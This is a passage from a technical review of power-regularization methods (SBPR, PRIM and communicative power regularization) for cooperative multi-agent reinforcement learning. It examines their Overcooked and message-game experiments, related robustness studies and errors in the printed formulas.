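2. At each time step, with probability p, it replaces j's action with one chosen to harm i. Otherwise j follows its policy. Earlier attacks don't affect the chance of another.
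3. PPO updates i's policy and value function from the episode. No other agent trains on it, so j doesn't learn from actions that its own policy did not choose.
4. The agents then swap roles, and the program also trains the networks that choose the harmful actions.

Li and Dennis set p equal to the penalty weight λ.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, used a similar scheme for a single agent, in which an adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability at each step. They alternate between finding the agent's best policy against the current adversary and finding the adversary's most harmful action in each state. They prove that, with exact calculations, this procedure converges to the best policy against such an adversary. The proof doesn't cover SBPR, where the co-player is also learning, but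 it clarifies that SBPR trains an agent for a co-player that is hostile in a fraction p of all steps.

The definition of power covers a single harmful action, and the p-adversarial game has at most one per episode. But in the 105-step cooking episodes, SBPR at λ = 0.25 subjects the ego agent to about 26 harmful actions.

The difference hardly matters when p is small, because attacks then rarely overlap. The expected loss is about p times the sum of power over the episode, which is the penalty at λ = p. Drawing attacks independently at each step therefore avoids the factor of T that separated p from λ in the existence proof.

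At larger values of p, the two objectives diverge. In the earlier example of a prize of 10 that a co-player could destroy at any of 20 steps, pursuing the prize at λ = 0.05 has a regularized score of 0. Under SBPR, the prize survives all 20 steps about 36% of the time, so the average return is 3.6. At λ = 0.25, the regularized score is −40, while the average return under SBPR is still slightly positive, at 0.03. An agent with no better option would therefore pursue the prize under SBPR but refuse it under the regularized objective.

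One advantage of repeated attacks is that an agent that has just been attacked can expect another attack, so it has no reason to start trusting the co-player again.

### PRIM: a counterfactual at every step

1. The agents act according to their policies in state s. The ego agent i receives a reward r, and the environment moves to state s′. The program records r + γV(s′), where V is i's value function.
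2. The program returns the simulator to s and repeats the step with the same action by i but a harmful action by co-player j. It records the corresponding sum, r_adv + γV(s′_adv).
3. The first sum minus the second is the estimate of j's power over i.
4. The program subtracts λ times this estimate from i's task reward. The episode continues from s′, and PPO trains on the reduced rewards.

Here is one step with invented numbers, for γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.25. The ego agent can use a shared bench, where the co-player could ruin its work, or its own slower bench.

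| | Shared bench | Own bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step: reward + 0.9 × next value | 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 | 1 + 0.9 × 46 = 42.4 |
| Harmful step: reward + 0.9 × next value | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 1 + 0.9 × 44 = 40.6 |
| Estimated power | 19 | 1.8 |
| Reward after the penalty | 1 − 4.75 = −3.75 | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 |
| Reward after the penalty + 0.9 × next value | 41.25 | 41.95 |

Without the penalty, the shared bench is better by 3.6. With it, the agent's own bench is better by 0.7, so PPO shifts probability towards that bench.

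Li and Dennis's pseudocode adds λ times a "power reward" to the task reward. This power reward is the negative of power, so adding it penalizes power. But the routine that computes power returns a positive number, so a programmer who uses that number without changing its sign would train agents to become more dependent on each other.

The pseudocode can also misestimate power, because it gives each agent one value function, which PPO trains on the penalized reward, while the definition of power counts only task reward. Suppose the ego agent can expect 40 more in task reward and 8 in future penalties, and a harmful action by the co-player would leave it with 10 in task reward and no further penalties. The co-player's power is 40 − 10 = 30, but the single value function gives (40 − 8) − 10 = 22. A second value function trained on task reward alone would correct this.

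PRIM resolves two problems with the printed objective. It discounts power at the same rate as task reward, because PPO discounts their combined total. It also favours the weaker kind of equilibrium, because PPO evaluates an action only by the rewards that follow it. In the earlier two-step game, PPO would give agent i no credit for reducing its exposure at the start. At λ = 0.4, i would therefore learn the cautious action if some training episodes begin in the Attack-Defense game.

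### Five supporting devices

Both algorithms could be slow or unstable on their own, so Li and Dennis added five devices.

**A learned adversary.** Trying every action to find the most harmful one is slow when there are many actions and impossible when actions are continuous. Instead, each agent trains a network for each co-player to choose the single action that most reduces the agent's return. If the network chooses badly, PRIM underestimates power. If the network chooses an action less harmful than the one the co-player actually took, the estimate is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

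Evidence from a related setting suggests that learned attackers can miss weaknesses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies attackers that distort what a single agent observes. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent often produced weak ones against another, so the paper tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

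Li and Dennis score the adversary on a normalized objective, the ego agent's starting value minus its final value. The adversary acts for only one step, so the final value depends mostly on the starting state. Suppose the ego agent's value is 90 in one state and 10 in another, and a harmful action lowers it by 10 in either, to 80 or 0. An adversary scored on the final value alone would do better by doing nothing in the second state, which leaves 10, than by attacking in the first, which leaves 80. The normalized objective gives it 10 for either attack and 0 for doing nothing. The best action in each state stays the same, but the training signal is less noisy.

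Power is defined over the agents' whole policies, but the training penalty uses the actions they actually sample. Suppose the ego agent uses the shared bench half the time, where the power over it is 6, and its own bench the other half, where the power over it is 0. A penalty based on its policy would be 3λ at either bench, so PPO could not link the exposure to the choice that caused it. With sampled actions, the penalty is 6λ at the shared bench and 0 at its own. Using sampled actions also avoids averaging over every combination of the co-players' actions.

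This shortcut can give the wrong result if the ego agent randomizes. In the earlier storeroom example, a program that searched for the worst action after seeing the coin toss would always empty the room with the tools, so randomizing would no longer help. The learned adversary avoids this problem because it sees only the state, not the ego agent's current action.

The value function estimates how much a harmful action would reduce the return with a single prediction. Measuring this directly would require playing out the rest of the episode. In a 105-step episode, that would take an average of 52 more simulated steps for every action tested at every step, and the results would be noisy, especially early in training.

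**Training from random states.** Li and Dennis start episodes in random states, which they call domain randomization. In their cooking game, an agent needs a long series of correct actions to earn anything, and starting partway through lets it learn the last actions first. PRIM also needs random starts to estimate values accurately. Well-trained agents seldom put the wrong ingredient in a pot, so a value function trained only on their normal play has little data on the states that follow such a mistake. Random starts provide that data and teach the ego agent to recover, which reduces the co-player's power.

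### The cost of rare attacks

Suppose a co-player could reduce the ego agent's return by D in some state. PRIM deducts λD every time the agent visits that state, while SBPR deducts D with probability λ and nothing otherwise. The average deduction is the same, but SBPR needs about 100(1 − λ)/λ visits to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of its value, regardless of D.

| λ | Harmful actions per 105-step SBPR episode | Visits needed for a 10% standard error |
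|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01, or one every 95 episodes | About 1 million |

A designer might use λ = 0.0001 when a single action could reduce the reward by 100,000, since the penalty would then be 10. At that weight, a batch of 50 episodes has a 59% chance of containing no attack. When an attack does occur, the loss of 100,000 can outweigh everything else in the batch. Li and Dennis expect SBPR to perform poorly at very small values of λ for this reason.

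PRIM has its own source of error, the value function. The simulator gives any immediate loss exactly, but later losses depend on the value function's estimates. If the value function is wrong, the penalty is wrong at every visit, and more visits of the same kind will not correct it. SBPR at least trains on what actually happened after an attack.

SBPR could attack more often than λ specifies and correct for the difference with importance sampling. This weights each episode by its probability under the intended attack rate divided by its probability under the rate used to collect it. Suppose λ is 0.0001 but SBPR attacks in 1% of steps. About 65% of episodes would contain an attack. An episode with exactly one attack would get a weight of about 0.03, and an episode with none would get about 2.8.

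*Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) goes further by choosing how to collect data to minimize training noise while keeping the estimates unbiased. Andam and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate a single agent's worst-case return from ordinary episodes, without collecting extra data. They warn that the weights, which multiply over the steps of an episode, can collapse to zero or explode. To limit this, they use short stretches of each episode and cap the weights. SBPR would probably need similar measures in long games.

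Mguni and colleagues replace random timing with a learned program, the Switcher, that chooses when to induce a fault and in which agent. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each fault, so it acts only where the damage exceeds the penalty. In a traffic simulation, it induced faults mainly at intersections and at entry and exit points. This method uses training time better than random attacks do, but the frequency of attacks no longer corresponds to λ. Instead, the penalty determines how cautious the agents become, and when it is near zero, they train against almost constant faults.

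### Doing without a resettable simulator

PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try another action, which is impossible with a physical robot or a live market. SBPR doesn't need to try a second action from the same state, but it starts episodes in random states, which still requires control over the simulator. Li and Dennis suggest learning a model of the environment instead, and several recent methods learn such models for other purposes.

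*MAGIC* compares actual and alternative actions using a network that learns to predict the next state. The researchers tested whether the network's predictions could distinguish actions with large effects on teammates from actions with small ones. Across three StarCraft maps, the score was 0.94 one step ahead and 0.49 ten steps ahead, where 0.5 is chance. The one-step score is encouraging for PRIM, which needs only one predicted step before it uses the value function.

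However, using a poor model can be worse than using none. On one map, agents won 95.6% of battles with the fully trained model, but only 86.8% with a model updated a quarter as often. A standard algorithm without the influence reward won 90.5%. PRIM might be even more sensitive to model errors, because it looks for the worst alternative instead of averaging over many random ones as *MAGIC* does. An adversary trained inside a faulty model would tend to find actions whose damage the model exaggerates.

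Chance events add noise to any such comparison. If a delivery arrives in the ordinary branch but not in the harmful one, PRIM counts the missing delivery as the co-player's power. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict, from what happened, how the outcome would have differed after another action under the same chance events. In one test, several agents shared a reward that depended on all their choices, so each agent had to separate its own effect from everyone else's. Testing three alternatives per agent in the real environment would take 31 interactions for ten agents, while the learned models needed one. These models were also easier to learn than ordinary ones, which had to predict the other agents' contributions from scratch.

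The models in that test learned from pairs of outcomes with the same chance events, which usually come from a simulator that can be reset. For a video game, Kim and colleagues instead adapted a model trained on ordinary recordings. An agent using the adapted model hit 3.8% of obstacles. An agent using the ordinary model hit 7.9%, though its results varied widely over 15 training runs. In both tests, the alternative actions were the agent's own, not harmful actions by a co-player.

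*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on ordinary transitions cannot, without further assumptions, determine what another action would have led to under the same hidden disturbance. PRIM doesn't need this information, because power is a difference between two averages, and each can be estimated separately. Using the same disturbances for both would only make the estimate less noisy.

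A model for PRIM must also include the other agents' behavior. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a component that predicts teammates' actions during imagined episodes. Replacing one of these predictions with a harmful action would produce PRIM's second branch. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) trains its models on stored data and then freezes them, so each agent can query them using only its own history. But stored data from cooperative agents may contain few harmful actions, and a frozen model cannot learn about them later.

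Another option is to learn Q-values for the agents' joint actions. Power is the difference between two such values, so a network that estimated both would make the second simulated step unnecessary, though it too would need examples of harmful actions. Andam and colleagues describe a single-agent method, WocaR-RL, that learns worst-case Q-values and gives extra weight to states where the ordinary value is furthest above the worst-case value.

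### An adversary for every pair

In Li and Dennis's method, each agent keeps its own model of every co-player as an adversary, so four agents need 12 models and ten need 90. When all agents share one reward, one adversary model per co-player is enough, because the co-player's action that most harms one agent also most harms the rest. Mguni and colleagues use this arrangement for their teams. When rewards differ, a co-player may have to act differently to harm different agents.

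*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network for all the attackers in simulated traffic. The network predicts how the vehicles around a self-driving car will move, and an extra input marks each one as an ordinary driver or an attacker. To measure one attacker's contribution, the program switches that vehicle back to ordinary driving and compares the outcomes. It can also select a second attacker when it predicts that the pair would do more damage than one alone, a case that Li and Dennis's pairwise measure doesn't cover. The method protects only one car, so a team with separate rewards would need either one such network per agent or another input to identify the target.

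## Experiments on teams in Overcooked

Li and Dennis tested both algorithms in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Two agents on a grid make soups and share the reward. To make a soup, they put three ingredients into a pot one at a time, start it cooking, fetch a plate, put the soup on it and deliver it. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with what it faces. Neither agent can take an ingredient back out of a pot.

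### A shared pot and two private ones

Li and Dennis designed a layout called Close-Pot-Far-Pot. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and the two recipes call for three onions or three tomatoes. Both agents can use a pot in the middle. Each also has a private pot that the other can't reach, but it is further away. A soup earns 20 points and an episode lasts 105 steps, which is enough time for one of three strategies:

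- The agents work as an assembly line at the shared pot and make 7 soups.
- One agent uses the shared pot, the other uses its private pot, and they make 9.
- Both use their private pots and make 8.

The nine-soup strategy earns the most, but it lets one agent spoil the other's soup. Suppose the onion agent is using the shared pot. On the way to its private pot, the tomato agent has to face the shared pot while holding a tomato. If it interacts with the shared pot at that moment, the tomato goes in with the onions and the soup matches neither recipe.

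Unlike in the factory example, where the assembly line was both the most productive arrangement and the most fragile, here it is the least productive, so an agent trained on task reward has no reason to learn it. The agents already work separately in the nine-soup strategy. If two private pots yield eight soups, each presumably yields four, and the shared pot yields five. If one agent stopped work for the whole episode, the other would still make four or five soups, at least as many as with two private pots, so the nine-soup strategy is riskier only if the partner interferes.

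### Results at λ = 0.25

The table shows the results at the end of training, with standard deviations over five trials.

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217.1 ± 47.9 | 203.8 ± 26.1 |
| SBPR | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 118.4 ± 40.3 | 71.1 ± 13.8 |
| PRIM | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 9.2 | 76.6 ± 18.6 |

Nine soups would be worth 180 points without discounting, so the rewards appear to be discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 and evenly spaced deliveries, nine soups are worth about 105 points and eight about 92. The baseline therefore probably learned the nine-soup strategy, while both penalized teams probably learned the eight-soup one. Power can exceed the reward because it is summed over every step of an episode.

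PRIM reduced the task reward by 10%, and cut power over agent 0 by 60% and over agent 1 by 62%. SBPR reduced the reward by about the same amount and cut power by 45% and 65%, respectively. These cuts in power are much larger than the variation between trials. The evidence that PRIM works better than SBPR at this λ is weaker, because PRIM did better only for agent 0, where SBPR's results varied widely. Li and Dennis attribute PRIM's advantage for agent 0 to its less noisy training data.

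The 10% loss is due to the kitchen's layout. Making eight soups instead of nine is an 11% drop, and none of the three strategies falls in between. If the private pots were further away, a team would lose more for the same protection.

The choice of λ also made the test fairly easy. Changing strategy loses about 10.5 points but removes about 130 units of power over each agent, so it is worthwhile at any λ above roughly 0.08. The λ used was 0.25, about three times that threshold. Li and Dennis say in their introduction that the Overcooked experiments demonstrate various trade-offs between power and reward, but they report only one λ for each version of the game. They tested a range only in the small matrix and coin games.

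Some power remains under PRIM even though neither agent can touch the other's private pot. This is probably because the agents share a reward, so either can lower the other's return by wasting its own time. One step in the wrong direction delays all of an agent's later soups. The team could remove this power entirely only by making no soup. The remaining power averages less than one point per step over 105 steps.

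### Removing parts of PRIM

A team that made no soup did appear in the ablations, experiments that each remove one component of a method. In this case, Li and Dennis removed the value function and measured the damage from each harmful action by playing out the rest of the episode. This was so slow that, in the time allowed for the other experiments, training completed only 2 million agent steps. The team scored zero task reward, and power over both agents was also zero. (The conference version gives three trials for this run, and the later preprint gives five.)

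The idle team had the best result on power in the experiment because its agents earned no reward that they could lose. Low power is therefore evidence of success only when considered with the task reward. The regularized objective combines the two, and the idle team scored 0 on it, compared with 50.6 and 53.9 for the two agents in the baseline.

Replacing the learned adversary with an exhaustive search over the six actions made little difference. Task reward was 94.5, and power was 93.6 ± 20.3 and 97.4 ± 27.1. Both power figures are slightly higher than PRIM's, but with five trials the difference could easily be due to chance. The result may not hold in games with many actions, which are the reason for learning an adversary.

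Removing the normalization of the adversary's objective didn't hurt the agents either. They earned 94.3, with power of 80.8 ± 14.5 and 59.1 ± 17.2. But the adversary learned poorly, even in the position where the tomato agent can spoil the soup by interacting. The agents may have done well anyway because λ was so high. About a third of the penalty would have been enough to make the eight-soup strategy worthwhile, so an adversary that found the attack only some of the time could still have trained them to avoid the shared pot. A weak adversary might hurt the agents more at a λ closer to the threshold.

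### Explosion

Li and Dennis also tested a version with much higher stakes, called Explosion. The layout is the same, but the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing two kinds causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. They set λ to 0.0001, so an agent loses 10 points for each step at which a co-player could cause an explosion.

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
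|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 ± 0.4 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 |
| SBPR | 105.0 ± 0.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 |
| SBPR, adversary always interacts | 65.5 ± 16.2 | 174 ± 176 | 218 ± 213 |
| PRIM | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 |

The row for the adversary that always interacts covers three trials, and the others cover five.

PRIM again reduced the reward by about 10%, and this time it removed more than 99.9% of the power. Losing 10.5 points per episode would be worthwhile if it prevented one explosion in every 9,500 episodes. PRIM left more ordinary power than in the first experiment. This makes sense at such a small λ, since an agent's penalty for 135 units of power is only about 0.01 points.

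The large standard deviations for the baseline and SBPR arise mainly because the agents took different roles in different trials. Only the agent at the shared pot risks an explosion, and either agent may end up there. The SBPR figures are consistent with agent 0 using the shared pot in four trials and agent 1 in the fifth. Adding the power over both agents removes most of this effect. The total is about 382,000 for the baseline and 376,000 for SBPR, which corresponds to nearly four steps per episode at which one wrong action would cause an explosion. SBPR therefore left the team almost as exposed to explosions as training without a penalty did.

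This happened even though the nine-soup strategy was not the best under the regularized objective. There, the exposed agent lost about 38 points from its nearly four dangerous steps, far more than it would lose by moving to its private pot. But SBPR attacks at random, and at λ = 0.0001 it would hit one of those steps in only about one in 2,700 of the exposed agent's episodes, so the agent had almost no chance to learn about the danger from the attacks.

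Li and Dennis conclude that both methods guide agents toward lower-power behaviour in the small games and both versions of Overcooked, but the table doesn't support this for SBPR in Explosion. They are more accurate when they discuss the table, where they write that only PRIM avoids catastrophically high power while giving up little reward. They also report that SBPR was very sensitive to its training settings, and that they had to limit the size of PPO's updates and make the agents explore for longer. Depending on the settings, the agents either ignored power or learned an assembly line that avoided explosions but earned less reward than PRIM's solution. The conclusion may refer to the assembly-line runs, but the SBPR row in the table, with a reward of 105.0, is clearly not one of them.

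Making the adversary stronger did not solve the problem. Interacting sets off an explosion, so an adversary that always interacts is effective from the start of training. Agents trained against it were subject to little power, but their reward was 37% below the baseline and 30% below PRIM's. According to Li and Dennis, SBPR needs an adversary that is still learning, so that the agents have time to learn to make soup before explosions become regular. PRIM has less of this problem because it subtracts a small fraction of the damage and lets the episode continue.

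### One harmful step and a lasting failure

These experiments cover two agents that share a reward and see the full state, in two versions of one layout. Because each agent has only one co-player, the experiments can't test how to combine the power of several co-players, or whether an agent would be vulnerable if two co-players failed together.

Every few hundred training iterations, Li and Dennis measured power by trying each harmful action and playing out the rest of the episode with the agents' policies made deterministic. The measurements therefore don't depend on the learned adversary or the value function, which could have been wrong in the same way during training and testing. But they use the same definition of power as the training penalty. The results are good evidence that PRIM reduces the damage from one harmful step, but they don't show how the team would do with a partner that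 kept failing.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) distinguish robustness, which is how well a team performs while a disturbance continues, from resilience, which is how well it performs from a disturbed state once the disturbance has ended. This distinction is a reason not to assume that one kind of protection implies the other. Apart from the harmful step itself, power as Li and Dennis define it depends on resilience, because the co-player returns to its policy immediately afterward.

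The study ran 82,620 experiments with three standard algorithms on simulated robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids. Some policies recovered well from disturbed states but failed under continuing disturbances, and others did the reverse. Protection against one kind of disturbance didn't reliably carry over to others. For instance, a team that coped with noise in every agent's actions could fail when there was noise in a single agent's observations.

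One of the study's tests, which mixes a harmful policy into one agent's behaviour with a weight of 0.2 throughout the episode, would suit Overcooked well. These conditions are close to those SBPR trains under at λ = 0.25. Running PRIM's agents through the same test would show whether low one-step power protects them from a partner that repeatedly acts harmfully.

The study also found that training settings affected results more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks. Li and Dennis had to tune SBPR heavily in Explosion, where it failed, so a different search over settings might have produced a better result, although the attacks would have been just as rare.

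### Teams that lose a member

Other researchers have tested teams with a member missing or malfunctioning for longer than a step. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams for StarCraft II combat with a method called IBAL. At the start of each episode, IBAL randomly splits the team into two groups. It hides the parts of each group's observations that reveal most about the other group, and sometimes replaces one group's actions with those that have the least mutual information with the other's, so the agents have to learn to fight when coordination breaks down.

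The table compares IBAL with QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams. It gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over five random seeds.

| Team | QMIX, full team | IBAL, full team | QMIX, one unit missing | IBAL, one unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 96.0 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 stalkers | 99.2 | 99.5 | 5.2 | 93.5 |
| 5 mixed units | 97.6 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| 8 marines | 92.8 | 99.3 | 13.3 | 87.0 |
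| 9 mixed units | 98.8 | 99.0 | 80.8 | 99.0 |
| 10 mixed units | 98.6 | 99.7 | 51.0 | 92.7 |

With two units missing, IBAL won 71% of battles with the team of nine, compared with 35% for QMIX, and 58% with the team of ten, compared with 1% for QMIX. None of the methods could win when the four smaller teams were missing two units.

Unlike the penalty in Overcooked, this protection did not visibly reduce performance when the team was complete. A small reduction might not show up in win rates near 100%, because a narrow win counts the same as an easy one. But IBAL also outperformed QMIX in three harder scenarios with randomly chosen units and starting positions, winning 52% to 78% of undisturbed battles compared with QMIX's 45% to 61%.

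The difference probably comes from the tasks more than from the methods. In Close-Pot-Far-Pot, agents must choose between the most productive strategy and a safer one. Nobody can remove a wrong ingredient, so an agent protects itself by avoiding the shared pot. In StarCraft, the skills that help a damaged team can also help an intact one. Teams trained with IBAL became less fragile by getting better at recovery. Healthy units moved forward to protect weakened ones, and wounded units followed a medic that had been driven away.

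The table may overstate IBAL's advantage because Lee and colleagues chose settings such as the maximum size of the attacked group from their ablation study, which included tests with one unit missing.

Lee and colleagues also tested teams trained against attackers that choose actions to minimize the team's estimated return, much like the adversaries in SBPR and PRIM. With one of eight marines missing, two such teams won only 25% and 19% of battles, compared with 87% for IBAL. Training against the most harmful actions may therefore give a team limited protection against losing a teammate. However, Lee and colleagues partly attribute the weakness of these attacks to QMIX, whose value estimates can be unreliable for unusual actions. SBPR and PRIM use PPO and might do better, but the comparison did not include them.

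Mguni and colleagues, whose Switcher chooses when to induce a fault, measured returns while agents were malfunctioning. Their method raised the average return in every task, by between 3% and 117%. The 117% gain is one of the least certain, because it is an improvement of 3.0 over a baseline return of 2.57 ± 3.14, from three seeds. The evidence is stronger in a pursuit game, where the return rose from 395 ± 15 to 480 ± 26. These figures come from episodes with faults, so they don't measure how much protection reduces returns when every agent works properly.

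In the pursuit game, Mguni and colleagues also replaced the Switcher with faults at random times, and the team did much worse. SBPR's attacks are random too, and in Explosion fewer than four of 105 steps were dangerous, so better timing might have helped there.

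## Limiting power exercised through messages

In Li and Dennis's experiments, every agent sees the full state, so no agent needs others to describe it. Agents with only a partial view often depend on messages, and a sender can harm an agent that acts on them.

Suppose a truck driver in the factory can't see which of two loading bays is free, and a dispatcher tells it. The driver earns 10 if it follows an honest message and 2 if it follows a false one. If it ignores the dispatcher and checks the bays itself, it earns 7 either way. Following messages earns more while the dispatcher is honest, but gives the dispatcher a power of 8 over the driver.

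*Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (Piazza, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), a revision of *The Power in Communication* (2024), extends the penalty to cases like this and names the method Communicative Power Regularization (CPR). The paper counts a message as misaligned if it lowers the recipient's performance, whatever the sender intended. This definition covers a dispatcher that misreads its screen, which can do as much harm as one that lies.

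### Power through actions and through messages

If sending a message is one of the co-player's actions, and the ego agent reads the message at the next step, the original power measure already covers it. In many systems, though, agents exchange messages before they act, so a false message can change what the ego agent does within the same step. The revised measure therefore replaces both the co-player's action and its message:

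> total power = (expected return on-policy) − (expected return after the most harmful action and message)

The printed formula needs two changes to match this description. It uses the same symbol for the ego agent's action in both terms, but a false message would not hurt the driver if the driver still went to the bay named in the honest message. The second term has to use the action the driver would choose after reading the false message. The formula also takes the minimum over only the co-player's actions, when it should take it over messages too.

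In the first version, Piazza and colleagues divide a co-player's power into two parts. Implicit power is the power it has without using the channel, which they calculate with an empty message. Communicative power is the power it has through messages. The revision renames these standard power and power of communication, and uses "communicative power" for their total.

The revision also defines total power as the sum of the two parts, which works only if one part is defined as the total minus the other. Suppose the dispatcher can also lower a barrier in front of the bays. The driver loses 6 if the dispatcher lowers the barrier, 8 if it sends a false message, and 9 if it does both, because a driver at the wrong bay loses little more from the barrier. Total power is 9 and implicit power is 6, which leaves 3 for communicative power, although a false message alone takes 8 from the driver. Adding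 the separate losses would give 14, more than the driver can lose. If a designer penalized the two parts separately, as Piazza and colleagues suggest, a penalty on the remainder would understate how much the driver depends on messages.

The measure can also miss harm that senders cause only as a group, because its formula changes one co-player's message at a time. Piazza and colleagues point out that several messages can be harmless individually but harmful when an agent combines them, and they intend the measure to cover such cases. Suppose a driver turns back when the average of three danger reports exceeds 5, and the honest reports are all 4. One sender raising its report to 6 would not make the driver turn back, but two doing so would, because the average would rise to 5.33.

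### What the agents trained on

The text of the first version describes a penalty, but the formula adds λ times a power term to the task value without a minus sign, which would reward exposure to others. The revision corrects this by defining the power reward as the negative of power.

The experiments used a simpler formula, which appears in both versions:

> training reward = r + λ × r_adv

Here r is the immediate reward and r_adv is the immediate reward after one harmful action and message. The plus sign is correct this time because the added term is the reward the agent still receives under attack, not the reward it loses.

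This training reward penalizes power less than the power-regularized objective does at the same λ. For a single step, that objective is (1 − λ)r + λr_adv. Dividing the training reward by 1 + λ, which doesn't change the best policy, gives the same form, with λ/(1 + λ) in place of λ. Under the power-regularized objective, the driver scores 10 − 8λ for following messages and 7 for ignoring them, so it stops following them when λ passes 0.375. Under the training reward, the scores are 10 + 2λ and 7 + 7λ, and the driver doesn't switch until λ passes 0.6. The two settings in the experiments, 0.75 and 0.25, therefore correspond to weights of about 0.43 and 0.2 in the power-regularized objective.

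The training reward also leaves out delayed harm, which is the larger simplification. A false report that sends a hunter to the wrong corner of a map may leave the reward unchanged at that step but lead to ten steps of searching afterwards. PRIM's value function would include the later loss, whereas r_adv would equal r.

### Red-Door-Blue-Door

In Red-Door-Blue-Door, a red agent and a blue agent each have a door to open. A separate communication agent tells the blue agent whether the red agent is adversarial, which helps the blue agent decide whether to open its door at once or wait. The blue agent earns 1 if the episode takes one step, 1/2 if it takes two, and so on, not counting an initial step for messages. It earns −1 if the doors are not open after 50 steps. The red agent receives the same reward if it is friendly and the negative of that reward if it is adversarial.

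Piazza and colleagues trained the agents with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, for 100,000 time steps and tested them for 1,000 episodes. The penalized agent had λ = 0.75. Episode lengths in the table include the step for messages.

| Blue agent | Setting as labelled | Blue's reward | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, in training | Cooperative | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| Trained against a hostile red agent, without harmful messages | Competitive | 0.475 | 3.01 |
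| Trained against a hostile red agent and harmful messages | Competitive | 0.499 | 3.00 |
| Penalized, in training | Cooperative | 0.464 | 3.00 |
| No penalty, tested with harmful messages | Competitive | 0.368 | 3.64 |
| Penalized, tested with harmful messages | Competitive | 0.497 | 3.02 |

When messages were harmful, the penalized agent did almost as well as an agent trained against them and scored 0.129 higher than an agent without the penalty. The unpenalized agent's score fell from 1.0 to 0.368, which Piazza and colleagues describe as a collapse. Most of that drop probably comes from facing a hostile red agent, because even an agent trained for that situation, with messages that were 92.5% accurate, scored only 0.475.

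The "cooperative" label on the penalized agent's training row is doubtful. In a cooperative game the red agent should share the blue agent's reward of 0.464, as it does in the baseline row, but the table lists −0.464. The label may describe only the communication agent, whose messages were 100% accurate, while the red agent was hostile. In that case, the fair comparison would be with 0.475 instead of 1.0, and the penalty would have barely reduced the reward in that setting. But the row would no longer show how the penalized agent does with a friendly partner.

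The rules of the game still give an idea of how much reward the penalty loses. The penalized agent's episodes last three steps, which limits its reward to 0.5, so it gives up at least half the reward if it also waits with a friendly partner. Assuming it earns 0.5 in that case, its average is higher than the unpenalized agent's only if the red side is hostile in more than about 80% of episodes. With the reported 0.464, the threshold is 81%. The revision calls the penalized strategy "slightly more cautious", which is an understatement if the strategy halves the reward.

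### Predator-Prey and Grid Coverage

In the second game, three predators with limited vision search a grid for one prey and tell each other what they see. They use IC3Net, an existing method for learning to communicate, and here they send messages at every step. The penalized team trained with λ = 0.25. The table gives the success rates.

| Condition | No penalty | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative training, with messages | 1.0 | 1.0 |
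| Test without messages | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Test in the competitive setting, with messages | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The unpenalized team did worse with competitive predators' messages than with no messages, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the result. Either the messages misled the team or the other predators' behaviour got in its way. The table doesn't separate these explanations, because the competitive setting can change both the messages and the behaviour.

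The penalty does not appear to lower the success rate in this game, but it could still lower the reward. The predators lose reward for every step they spend searching, and a team that relied less on messages could take twice as long to find the prey and still have a success rate of 1.0.

In both games, the penalized agents do about as well as agents could by ignoring messages altogether, a result a designer could also get by removing the channel. The penalty is more useful if agents keep using messages when the benefit justifies the risk, but neither game tests this. The revised paper addresses the question with a third environment, Grid Coverage, in which each agent uses a graph neural network to combine its own features with those of nearby agents. Piazza and colleagues report results over 100 trials and conclude that CPR improves resilience without giving up useful communication. This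 makes the revised paper's case stronger than the original's, which rested on the two small games.

The evidence from those two games is thin. Neither the Predator-Prey success rates nor the Red-Door-Blue-Door rewards of 0.368 and 0.497 have error estimates. Piazza and colleagues also mention a simpler way to reduce dependence on messages by dropping some at random during training. They argue that their method is better targeted because it trains agents on harmful messages specifically, but they didn't compare the two methods in either game.

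### Lost messages and false ones

Later work on unreliable channels suggests that randomly dropping messages during training would have been a strong alternative, at least in the test without messages. In a pursuit task from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), a team trained with perfect communication scored 75.9 when every message arrived and 1.5 under the heaviest message loss. A team trained with 20% of its messages missing scored 70.3 and 68.7 in the same two conditions.

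The paper's own method goes further by rewarding mutual information between an agent's actions and the messages that reach it, and penalizing mutual information with messages that don't. Most researchers reward influence over actions, so this penalty is unusual. Under the heaviest message loss, the reward alone raised the pursuit score from 68.7 to 81.7, the penalty alone to 120.4, and both together to 138.0. The standard deviations are between 64 and 88, so the ranking is uncertain. In a second task, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the reward and the penalty each made only a small difference alone.

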